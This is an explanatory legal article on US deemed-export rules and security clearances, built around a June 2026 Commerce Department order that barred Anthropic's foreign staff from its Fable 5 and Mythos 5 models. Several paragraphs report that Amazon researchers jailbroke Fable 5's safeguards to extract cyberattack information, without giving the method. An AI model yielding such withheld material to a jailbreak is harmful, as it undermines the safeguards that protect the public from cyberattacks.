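# Legal limits on which employees may work on an AI model

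## How the law limits who may work on a technology

Governments can restrict a technology by restricting who may handle it. The United States does this mainly through export control law, which covers sharing technology with certain people inside the country as well as shipping it abroad. For example, if an engineer from India works in San Francisco on a temporary work visa and a colleague shows the engineer controlled source code, the law treats this as an export to India, even though the code has not left the building. If the company would need a government licence to send the code to India, it needs one before the colleague shows it to the engineer.

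Lawyers call this a deemed export. Defence contractors, chipmakers and research universities have worked under the rule for decades, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. It became urgent for AI companies in June 2026, when the Commerce Department barred the foreign staff of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, from two of the company's newest models. The other common limit on staff is the security clearance, for which a government investigates a person before deciding whether they may see classified information. The two limits exclude different people, since an immigrant with a green card is exempt from the deemed-export rule but generally cannot get a clearance.

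### US persons and foreign persons

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. BIS defines a foreign person as any individual who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident (green card holder) or a "protected individual" under immigration law. Protected individuals are mainly refugees and people who have received asylum. Anyone in these three categories is a US person. Congress wrote the same test into the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute that authorizes the EAR (text on CustomsMobile).

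| Who sees the controlled source code | Status | What the law makes of it |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen in San Francisco | US person | No export |
| Green card holder in San Francisco | US person | No export |
| Refugee or person with asylum in San Francisco | US person | No export |
| Indian citizen in San Francisco on an H-1B, the temporary visa for skilled workers | Foreign person | Deemed export to India |
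| British citizen in the London office, to whom San Francisco sends the code | Foreign person | Ordinary export to the United Kingdom |
| Indian citizen in the London office, where the code already is | Foreign person | Deemed re-export to India |

Only a status that the government has already granted counts. An H-1B engineer who has waited years for a green card remains a foreign person until the government grants it. Under a provision of the immigration statute that the Justice Department (2024) reproduces in an administrative ruling, a permanent resident who does not apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible stops being a protected individual. This does not affect the resident's status under export rules, because the EAR definition names permanent residents separately from protected individuals.

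A US citizen at the London desk is not a foreign person, but sending the code there is still an export, because the term covers almost any transmission out of the country. The EAR also have a second, wider definition of "US person" that includes anyone physically in the United States. It applies only to certain provisions, including the ban on supporting foreign weapons programmes. The Indian engineer in San Francisco is therefore a US person under that ban and may not, for example, support a foreign missile programme where the ban applies, but is still a foreign person under the rules on what the engineer may see at work.

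Press reports mostly use a different term, "foreign national", which can mislead, as it did with the June 2026 order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described an order against access by "any foreign national", including foreign nationals it employs. The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence for transfers "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). In everyday English, a French citizen with a green card is a foreign national. Fortune (2026) read the phrase that way and reported that the order covered Anthropic's "non-citizen employees".

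The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) treat "foreign national" as a synonym of "foreign person", so a French citizen with a green card is neither. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has not always used the terms this way. An answer in its *Deemed Exports FAQs* applies the rule to "any foreign national" and then makes an exception for green card holders, who would need no exception if the two terms meant the same. However, the letter used the regulatory definition, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Its ban on foreign persons therefore covered a researcher in San Francisco on an H-1B visa but not a colleague with a green card. The letter also covered every foreign destination, so it affected US citizens in London too.

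### How a deemed export arises

The rule is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, at 15 CFR 734.13. A company must answer four questions to determine whether the Indian engineer may see the file.

1. Is this a controlled item of the right kind?
2. Would the engineer's contact with it be a release?
3. Is the engineer a foreign person and, if so, of which country?
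4. Do the rules require a licence for this item and that country?

Everything located in the United States is subject to the EAR, and so is everything of US origin anywhere in the world, with exceptions for published software, the results of fundamental research and the contents of patents. A deemed export, however, can involve only "technology" or source code. Technology means the information necessary to develop, produce, use or maintain an item, and it can take the form of a blueprint, a manual or a conversation. Source code is a program in the form in which programmers write it.

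Section 734.13 expressly excludes object code, the translated version that a computer runs, from deemed exports. The engineer can therefore run the finished program in San Francisco without a deemed export. Emailing the same program to London is still an export, because the exclusion covers only what people see inside the United States. The distinction makes sense for ordinary software, where reading the source code teaches an engineer how the product works and running the program teaches much less. It is far less obvious whether the numbers that make up an AI model are more like source code or object code.

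A release takes place when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or when somebody passes on the technology or source code in speech or writing. Handing over a password also counts if the person doing so knows that an unauthorised release will follow. The possibility of access is not enough, so an employee who has permission to open a folder but never opens it has not received a release. The State Department confirmed this for the parallel rules on weapons in the Federal Register (2016), stating that actual access to technical data is a release but theoretical or potential access is not. BIS took the same position in a rule that year, according to the Harvard Law Review essay.

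The EAR treat the release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The Bureau of Industry and Security explains that only the latest status obtained counts, not place of birth, so an engineer who was born in China and later became a Canadian citizen is treated as Canadian. Most licence requirements depend on the country, so sharing a file with a citizen of China may require a licence even if sharing it with a Canadian does not.

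Permission becomes necessary only at the fourth question, and often it isn't needed even then. The code might not be on the Commerce Control List, which lists the items BIS singles out for control, or a standing exception might cover the engineer's country. Just Security notes that such exceptions exist for nationals of partner countries, but that there is no comparable exception for nationals of China, the largest source of elite AI researchers trained abroad. The employer has to apply for permission for them. Each application covers one named person and includes a résumé, which officials check for signs that the technology might be passed on. Until they decide, the employer has to keep that person away from the controlled work.

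### The is-informed letter

A company can normally look up its obligations in the published rules, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also create a new one by writing to a single company. Nine provisions of the EAR allow this, each for a particular danger, such as nuclear, missile or chemical weapons work. Under the provision that Lutnick cited in June 2026, BIS may inform a company "individually by specific notice" that specific exports now need a licence. It may do so only if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will serve military intelligence in one of a named set of countries, including China and Russia. Exporters call such a notice an is-informed letter.

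The duty takes effect as soon as the company knows of it. The Bureau of Industry and Security specifies that if an export is already in transit, the company may not proceed until it has a licence. Officials review applications under the military-intelligence provision with a presumption of denial, so an employer that applies on behalf of a foreign engineer should expect a refusal.

Before the Commerce Department applied this kind of letter to AI models, it had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The department does not publish the letters, and public restrictions often follow them. Those earlier letters concerned particular buyers. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*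 (2026), classes the June letter as the same instrument, but the June letter applied to every foreign person, including the company's own employees, so a Canadian researcher was in the same position as a Chinese one.

A government can issue the letter quickly and secretly, which is useful when it has just learned of a danger but also means that few people check the letter beforehand. According to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July 2026 that the June letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to.

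### The stricter rules for weapons

Weapons and related technical data fall under a separate regime, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department runs. Under the definitions in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), the ITAR and the EAR classify the same individuals as foreign, but the ITAR's rules for them are harsher.

Under ITAR, a release counts as an export to every country where the person holds permanent residency or holds, or has ever held, citizenship, according to *Key Definitions*, Boston College's guidance for its researchers. The law firm Wilson Sonsini gives the example of a citizen of Haiti who later becomes a citizen of Canada. This person is Canadian under the EAR, but both Canadian and Haitian under ITAR. In February 2022 the State Department proposed to stop counting citizenships that a person has given up, but Boston College's guidance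 still had the older test in August 2026. The difference between the EAR and ITAR may decide the case of the engineer who was born in China and is now Canadian, because ITAR has a policy of denying licenses for Chinese nationals.

ITAR restricts help as well as information. Its definition of an export, which CustomsMobile reprints, includes performing a defence service for the benefit of a foreign person, in the United States or abroad. An American engineer can therefore break the rule by helping a foreign person, even without handing over a document.

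### Nationality limits and clearance limits

Under a nationality limit, an agency defines a category of people, and the employer sorts its staff using passports, green cards and visas. Officials assess an individual only if the employer applies for a licence. This is cheap and quick, and the evidence is easy to check, but it reveals little about the individual. The check clears a citizen with large debts to a foreign official but not a visa holder with a blameless record of twenty years. Employers also cannot cite the EAR or ITAR as a reason to reserve a job for citizens, because neither contains any hiring requirement, according to the Justice Department's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024).

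Before granting a security clearance, the government investigates the individual and weighs what it finds, including foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability. President Clinton's *Executive Order 12968* (1995) set the basic rules for access to classified information. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2016), a candidate must be doing work for the federal government, as an employee or a contractor, that requires classified material. A researcher at a purely commercial AI company therefore cannot get a clearance, even if willing to be investigated.

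A US security clearance also restricts nationality, more tightly than the export rules do. In general only citizens are eligible, which excludes green card holders and refugees, even though they may see any export-controlled file without a licence. Other non-citizens may qualify for a Limited Access Authorization. ClearanceJobs' *Security clearances for non-U.S. citizens* describes this as a rare exception for people with an unusual skill that the government urgently needs, and in general the government has to show that no cleared person is available. Requiring clearances for work on an AI model would therefore exclude more immigrants than the June 2026 order did, as well as every citizen who had not yet been through an investigation.

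### What "access" means inside an AI developer

Either kind of limit has to apply to some form of access, and an AI company's staff can have three quite different forms of access to a model.

Some employees work with the model weights, the numbers the model learned in training, and with the code that trains and runs it. Anyone who copies the weights and the code that runs them has a working model they can use anywhere. This kind of access fits export law best. The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that training code is source code in the ordinary sense and that giving someone the weights is probably a release of technology. Few employees need to be able to move the raw weights.

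A larger group of employees uses and tests an unreleased model by typing requests and reading the answers, without handling its weights. An internal model is typically more capable than the public version and has fewer restrictions, so its answers can themselves be a legal problem. Just Security gives the example of testing a model's knowledge of chemical or biological weapons, which could release controlled information to whoever runs the test, even if no rule controls the model itself. The employer also cannot always tell beforehand whether an answer will fall under the EAR or the stricter ITAR.

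Finally, employees use the same product as customers. They send a prompt over the internet and get a reply, without seeing the weights or source code. Lawyers dispute whether this can count as a release. Yet losing this access may disrupt the most work, because people in every part of a company can use the product for their daily tasks. A rule that covered only the weights would affect a small group, and an employer could manage their access with individual licences and a technology control plan, which sets out in writing who may access what. The June 2026 letter named the models themselves and did not separate the three kinds of access, and Anthropic understood it as an order to suspend all three for its foreign staff.

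## The June 2026 order barring foreign staff from two Anthropic models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the Commerce Department barred the company from giving any foreign person, including its own employees, access to either model without a licence. The department exempted Anthropic's foreign staff for one of the two models on June 26 and withdrew the whole order on June 30. While the order was in force, most of the public argument was about a security flaw in a product.

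### Two versions of one model

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same underlying capabilities, but Fable 5 has more safeguards (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic had restricted Mythos from the start, and in early April it gave an earlier version only to selected companies, through Project Glasswing, because it feared that others would misuse the model's skill in cybersecurity, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access*. A model that can find unknown software flaws helps attackers as well as the people who repair them. In June Anthropic limited Mythos 5 mostly to vetted organisations, DW reported, and offered Fable 5 to the public.

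Everything therefore depended on Fable 5's safeguards. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A narrow jailbreak works only in particular circumstances, while a universal one unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic said that before the launch it had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours in total with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. It had also warned at the launch that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually.

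A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release after these tests (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). Anthropic has a partnership with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test models before release (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). The Commerce Department may therefore have helped to test Fable 5 before restricting it.

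### The letter of June 12

On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned senior officials that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and obtained information about cyberattacks that the model should have withheld. *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) bases this account on reports from several outlets. Some reports name Mythos 5 as the jailbroken model instead. The two versions differ less than they seem to, because Fable 5's safeguards are meant to keep customers from using Mythos's abilities.

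The warning prompted a series of meetings at the White House on Friday with President Trump and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Washington Examiner. Officials also had several calls with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. At 5:21 pm Eastern time the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and late that night it switched off both models for all customers worldwide.

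Lutnick's letter, which News Times quotes, required Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license" before any export or transfer of the two models to a foreign person or destination. Officials grant such a licence for a particular transaction after examining an application. The letter made no exception for people who already worked with the models. Once it arrived, for example, Anthropic would have needed a licence before a Canadian researcher on a work visa in San Francisco could go on using Mythos 5, even if the researcher had helped to train it.

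Lutnick imposed the requirement "until further notice". He explained how to apply for a licence and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for a breach, Reuters reported. He relied on two provisions of export law, but lawyers soon disputed whether they cover such a requirement. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

The letter's terms left US persons inside the United States free to use both models. According to Mayer Brown, Anthropic shut them out as well because it could not block only foreign persons at short notice. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, and it had no means of screening them by nationality. The order was much easier to apply to staff, because a US employer has to check every new hire's permission to work and so has a good idea of who is on a visa. Anthropic could therefore have obeyed that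 part of the order without closing the models to everyone in the company.

### Why the government acted

Lutnick wrote in the letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Reuters. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg News report carried by News Times, and Anthropic complained that he had given no specific details.

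David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak in Fable 5. He said the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the controls when he refused. Senior officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them and had used export controls as a last resort. Nolan, who relays both accounts, writes that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly told Amodei on one of the calls that he was making a bad decision.

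Anthropic described the same jailbreak as narrow. It had reviewed a demonstration that turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and it found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find such vulnerabilities without a jailbreak. It also said the government had given it only verbal evidence. In its view, a standard requiring a model's recall over such a finding would halt nearly all new releases by every leading developer.

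Neither side denied that someone had got past a safeguard, and in both accounts Amodei resisted the government's view of it. The accounts differ on how serious the flaw was and how much time Anthropic had to deal with it. A source familiar with the company told Nolan that Anthropic had 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing earlier about a threat to national security. This is consistent with the officials' account if hours of calls ended in a 90-minute deadline. An official also told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Axios gives no date for that attempt, but if it came before June 9, it is hard to reconcile with the Reuters source's statement that the government had approved the launch.

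Anthropic judged the seriousness of the flaw by what the jailbreak had produced so far, which it said was little, while an administration official pointed to what the model could do. The official told Axios that no other model on the market had reached the capability of Mythos, as Nolan reports. If GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, the demonstration was not dangerous. A similar method might still have unlocked something worse, and Anthropic's best evidence against that is the thousands of hours of testing that produced no universal jailbreak. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, sided with the company in an open letter on June 14 and asked the administration to lift the restrictions.

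Semafor reported that the government also suspected a group with links to China of having already used the jailbreak, but Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos with it, and that it bars use of its products from within China. Later that month, Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) added that officials thought some partners with access to Mythos were too close to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications provider. One official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks.

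No official in these accounts accused a foreign employee of Anthropic of anything; the officials spoke about customers, partners and the jailbreak. The order probably covered staff because a licence requirement for all foreign persons includes employees unless someone writes an exception, and Lutnick did not write one until two weeks later. A less likely explanation is that officials feared a foreign intelligence service would get the model's abilities through employees. That could have been a reasonable worry, since anyone inside the company who could use Mythos 5 directly did not need a jailbreak.

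Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that some observers doubted security was the real reason for the order and saw it as further punishment for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Sacks denied any connection. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the administration, wrote that he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare" against one company or extreme hawkishness. Others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, argued that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, a government will eventually believe it.

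### Inside the company

According to a New York Times account of the shutdown inside Anthropic, summarised by NDTV, executives learned on Friday that they would have to suspend access for foreign users. The news caused panic across the company, and staff filled internal discussions with questions about what the threat was. Nearly a week later, many workers still had little idea why the government had acted.

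Employees are unlikely to have had more warning than their executives, who had 90 minutes according to the account most favourable to the company. The order came at the end of a working week, so teams had no working day in which to hand over a foreign member's tasks.

Anthropic stopped its foreign staff from using the two models, according to Just Security. The number of people affected is unclear. Albergotti wrote in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (2026) that many of the company's employees are foreign nationals, but gave no number, and Just Security notes that AI companies do not publish such figures. A count of foreign-born staff would overstate the number affected, because it would include naturalised citizens and green card holders, who could keep their access under the letter.

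Lutnick had named only Fable and Mythos, so foreign staff could still use Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, the latest of its less powerful models.

It is less clear whether colleagues who were US persons could still use the models. The letter did not stop Anthropic from keeping Fable 5 and Mythos 5 running internally for staff with US citizenship or a green card. In its statement, the company wrote both that it was disabling the models for "all our customers" and that it was removing access for "all users", a term that may or may not include employees. If Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, foreign staff were no worse off than their colleagues, and the whole company temporarily lost its best tools. If US persons kept their access, the order divided teams by immigration status, and managers would have had to move work from one group to the other.

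Neither Anthropic's statement nor NDTV's summary covers what managers told foreign employees that evening, whether they gave them other work, or whether the company applied for a licence for any of them. Applying would have had little point if officials meant to refuse, and the rules Lutnick cited carry a presumption of denial. The press reported that senior technical staff travelled to Washington that weekend and met Commerce Department officials on Monday, June 15, and that the two sides then negotiated almost every day.

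### The exemption of June 26

Lutnick sent a second letter on Friday, June 26, this time to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer. He wrote that the talks had "yielded significant progress" and that appropriate safeguards were now in place to let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5. An annex listed the partners, more than 100 US institutions including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to these organisations, their foreign employees, or its own foreign employees.

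Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that the letter dealt explicitly with deemed exports. If the first letter's June 12 requirement had covered only customers, Anthropic's staff would not have needed an exemption two weeks later. The Commerce Department had evidently meant, or at least come to accept, that a foreign employee in San Francisco who used Mythos 5 was receiving an export.

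The second letter did not mention Fable 5, so the original requirement still applied to that model. For four days, foreign staff were under different rules for each of the two models.

| Who would use the model | Both models, June 12 to 26 | Mythos 5, June 26 to 30 | Fable 5, June 26 to 30 | Both models after June 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic employee on a visa in San Francisco | Licence needed | No licence | Licence needed | No licence |
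| Foreign employee of a listed organisation | Licence needed | No licence | Licence needed | No licence |
| Foreign employee of an unlisted organisation | Licence needed | Licence needed | Licence needed | No licence |
| US person in the United States | No licence | No licence | No licence | No licence |

An Anthropic researcher on a visa could use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, which is the same model with more safeguards. This was backwards if the aim was to keep dangerous abilities away from foreign staff. Treating the models differently makes more sense for customers. Mythos 5 went to a short list of organisations that officials could check one by one, whereas releasing Fable 5 meant releasing it to the public, and people close to the talks told Semafor that the two sides were still working towards that. Lutnick seems to have organised the letter around customers and added the employees to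 it. A clause letting Anthropic's staff use both models would not have exposed anyone outside the company to anything new.

The first letter had also covered Americans who worked for Anthropic in London, but the exemption, as Semafor and Axios quote it, names only the company's "foreign national employees". Read literally, the exemption let a British engineer in London use Mythos 5 without a licence but not an American colleague in the same office, which officials are very unlikely to have intended.

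Lutnick did not explain which safeguards had changed his mind. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that it was unclear how Anthropic had dealt with the original concerns. In the published passages, Lutnick set no condition for employees, such as a background check or a list of approved names, and he again made no distinction between a Canadian and a Chinese citizen. The department restored access to all the foreign staff as a group on June 26, just as it had barred them on June 12.

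Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed. Anthropic replied that it was working to restore these organisations' access to Mythos 5 as quickly as possible and hoped to make Fable 5 generally available again.

### The end of the controls on June 30

The following Tuesday, Lutnick announced on X that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had reassessed the risks and that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn". Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that the announcement ended the licence requirement for both models and expressly included deemed exports. By July 1 Anthropic had restored Fable 5 worldwide. The licence requirement for its foreign staff had lasted 14 days for Mythos 5 and 18 days for Fable 5.

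At the same time, and perhaps in return, Anthropic promised to cooperate more closely with the government. According to Bove, it promised to give federal authorities its frontier models before release so that they could look for weaknesses, and to set up research teams to make sure the models did not conflict with government priorities. It also promised to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks and a shared plan for responding to them. Anthropic had commercial reasons to settle, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public and investors would not like the government being able to switch off its products.

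These promises concern the models and don't address who works on them. Nobody announced a vetting scheme for Anthropic's staff or a new rule on which roles a foreign person may hold. Lutnick based the withdrawal on the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models. He did not concede that an employee's use of a model falls outside export law, so BIS can still take the position that export law covers it.

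### The plan to bar foreign staff at every lab

Before the dispute with Anthropic began, some officials had suggested a much wider restriction that would have barred foreign employees at US AI labs from access to frontier models. Industry objections kept the idea out of the executive order on AI that Trump signed in June. Just Security attributes this account to The Information, a technology news outlet. The account doesn't name the officials or include a draft text, so it is unclear how far the proposal got, or whether it would have covered every use of a model or only access to the weights.

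The order Trump issued on June 2 was milder. It required national security agencies to strengthen their cyber defences and set up a cybersecurity clearinghouse, and it gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring what AI models can do, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). Developers could choose to give the government access to certain powerful models for up to 30 days before a wider release. The scheme deliberately avoided licences, which Sacks had opposed because he thought they would favour the biggest companies.

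Ten days later Lutnick required a licence anyway, for two models at one company, and Anthropic's foreign staff came under much the same restriction that the industry had just talked officials out of. The published accounts don't show whether he meant to revive the earlier plan or wrote a letter about customers that also happened to cover employees. But people at other companies already knew that officials had considered a ban, which explains why they took the staff clause so seriously. The Information reported concern at OpenAI and elsewhere about a crackdown on foreign AI talent.

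OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff on Slack that weekend that OpenAI had made a strong case to the government that keeping a lead in AI requires recruiting top talent regardless of nationality. He also admitted that much was still unknown and said OpenAI was trying to work out what the action against Anthropic meant for other companies. The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026) relays the message from The Information's report.

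American AI labs do depend on foreign researchers, though the usual figures exaggerate how many people such an order would reach. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, estimated that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated, according to Just Security. That 70 percent includes Americans who studied abroad and immigrants who have become citizens or permanent residents, none of whom are foreign persons under export rules. Still, Albergotti thought that applying the order to every lab might make developing frontier models illegal in practice, because so many foreigners work on them. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, expected the order to persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American labs to return to China, according to Kahn.

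A week before the letter to Anthropic, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 had directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies secure their most advanced models. The memorandum listed help with vetting personnel as one possible form of assistance. Another part of the government then excluded foreign employees without checking any of them individually.

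### Pressure on other developers

On June 18, four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence the department had of a risk from foreign military intelligence, whether other models had the same capability, and when officials had first raised their concerns with Anthropic. They also asked whether the department had sent, or intended to send, similar letters to any other frontier developer. They requested an answer by June 26.

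By then the government had already asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages because of security concerns, according to *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model* by Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati. OpenAI agreed, and on June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic, it gave the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. This was a request rather than a licence requirement, and it restricted only customers' access, so OpenAI's foreign engineers could keep working on the model.

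An administration official told Axios in June that any future model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the government before release. That requirement need not involve employees, but an order in the form Lutnick used would cover them unless officials exempted them. After the controls ended, Just Security warned that the settlement applied only to Anthropic's two models and that any lab could face similar action over a future one. Employees might not hear of such an order in advance, because the department does not publish its letters. Axios reported the June 12 order the same day, with details from an administration official, and Anthropic then had to explain to its customers why two products had stopped working. If an order applied only to a company's own staff, the company would have no disruption to explain to customers, so the public might learn of it only if an official or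 an employee told the press.

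## Whether giving an employee access to a model is an export

The Commerce Department can require a licence for an employee's work only if the work involves an export in the legal sense. Lutnick's letter covered both "sending or taking" the two models out of the country and "release of the model" to a foreign person, according to the Harvard Law Review essay. For a researcher on a visa in San Francisco, only the release matters. The department withdrew the order before any court decided whether using a model is a release. The department's case is strongest for employees who handle the weights and weakest for those who only type prompts and read the answers, although an answer can sometimes be controlled technology itself.

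### Model weights

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the weights the "cleanest fit" for export law, because they are the technology itself. Customers never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would affect the company's foreign staff but not ordinary customers. Rozenshtein warned that such a control might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

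The deemed-export rule excludes object code, but that exclusion may not cover model weights. It applies to software, and weights may belong to the separate category of technology, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put them in a 2025 rule discussed below. The argument for excluding weights is that they resemble object code, since nobody can read them the way a programmer reads source code, and a computer needs them to run the model. But weights also give their holder more than a finished program usually does, because the holder can train the model further and remove its safeguards.

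The employee must also actually receive the weights. An engineer who copies them to another machine has clearly done so. The case is less clear for an engineer who starts a job that loads the weights onto a server but who cannot open the files. The definition of a release is easier to apply to a document that somebody reads than to weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody reads.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

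The AI Diffusion Rule put model weights on the Commerce Control List in the last days of the Biden administration (BIS, 2025). The new entry covered models trained with at least 10^26 mathematical operations, according to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, and companies needed a licence to send such weights to any country. The rule excluded any model trained with less computation than needed to match the best model whose weights were already public.

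The rule was also much less strict about employees than Lutnick was. BIS exempted deemed exports to "permanent regular employees" of any company with its headquarters, or its parent's headquarters, in one of 19 listed places. The list included the United States and allies and partners such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom. The exemption depended on where the employer was based and did not mention the employee's nationality. Under this rule, a Chinese citizen with a permanent job at Anthropic could have worked with the weights without a licence, but a visiting researcher from Canada who did not meet the definition of a permanent employee would have needed one.

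BIS had no reason to write this exemption unless it thought that giving an employee the weights was otherwise a deemed export. The rule therefore supports the department on the legal question, but it also shows that officials considered the same employees a year and a half earlier and chose not to require licences for them.

The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, and companies had to comply from May 15, according to the GAO, the audit office that works for Congress. On May 13, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement officials not to apply it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, where the law firm Miller & Chevalier still found it in mid-2026. Rozenshtein wrote that President Trump rescinded the rule immediately on returning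 to office, and the Harvard Law Review essay dates the rescission to May 2025, but BIS's own documents show that it took longer.

BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which says the rule was never enforced. The new rule took effect on November 19, 2026, and removed the entry for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

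When Lutnick wrote to Anthropic in June 2026, a control on weights was still in the regulations but not enforced, and it had an exemption that would have covered most of Anthropic's foreign staff. The exemption was no defence against the letter, because it lifted only the licence requirement in its own paragraph and Lutnick had created a new requirement under a different provision. It would still have been useful in court as evidence of how BIS had recently judged the risk from such employees.

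Since November, the Commerce Control List has had no entry specifically for model weights. Giving weights to a foreign engineer is probably still a release, but it normally needs no licence unless officials impose a requirement by letter or write a new rule.

### Using a model without receiving it

Most employees who use a model do so remotely and never handle its weights, and BIS has long treated such use as a service rather than an export.

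In January 2009 BIS advised that providing computing capacity over a network is not subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and it confirmed this in 2014. It similarly advised that a US company does not export software by letting people abroad use it on the company's own server, provided that they cannot download it and do not receive any code, software licence key or controlled technology. The law firm Wiley describes this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Mayer Brown adds a third opinion, from 2011, and reads all three to mean that remote use is not an export, deemed or otherwise, unless technology or source code is transferred. Companies widely relied on the opinions, and all three were still on the BIS website in June 2026.

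A foreign employee who asks Claude to summarise a contract fits this description well. The employee sees an answer but not the model's weights, design or source code. BIS's 2016 rule supports this view. It does not count potential access as a release, and BIS added there that even seeing an item briefly is not necessarily one. The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that treating a prompt and its answer as a release of the model is "a considerable stretch".

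The exclusion of object code is a further reason to think that letting an employee on a visa in San Francisco use a model is not a deemed export. If Anthropic may give that employee a finished program, it would be odd if letting the employee use one on a server were a deemed export. The exclusion does not cover a colleague in London, so for that colleague the company has to rely on the advisory opinions.

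These opinions protect employees only while they use the model as a customer would. They don't cover an engineer who can also read the source code or open the weights. BIS can also revise its opinions, as it did in a public policy statement on chips and AI training in May 2025, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. In June 2026, however, Lutnick departed from the established reading in a private letter to one company.

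Congress has considered giving BIS the power that Lutnick assumed it had. The Remote Access Security Act would extend the Commerce Department's authority to foreign persons who use controlled US technology remotely. Rozenshtein explains that the House passed it in January 2026 because export controls had not traditionally covered such use. The bill was still pending on June 30, according to Mayer Brown. The firm takes the bill as a sign that existing law does not cover remote access. A court might give this argument some weight, but probably not much, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle a doubt about existing law, and a bill that only one chamber has passed does not change the law.

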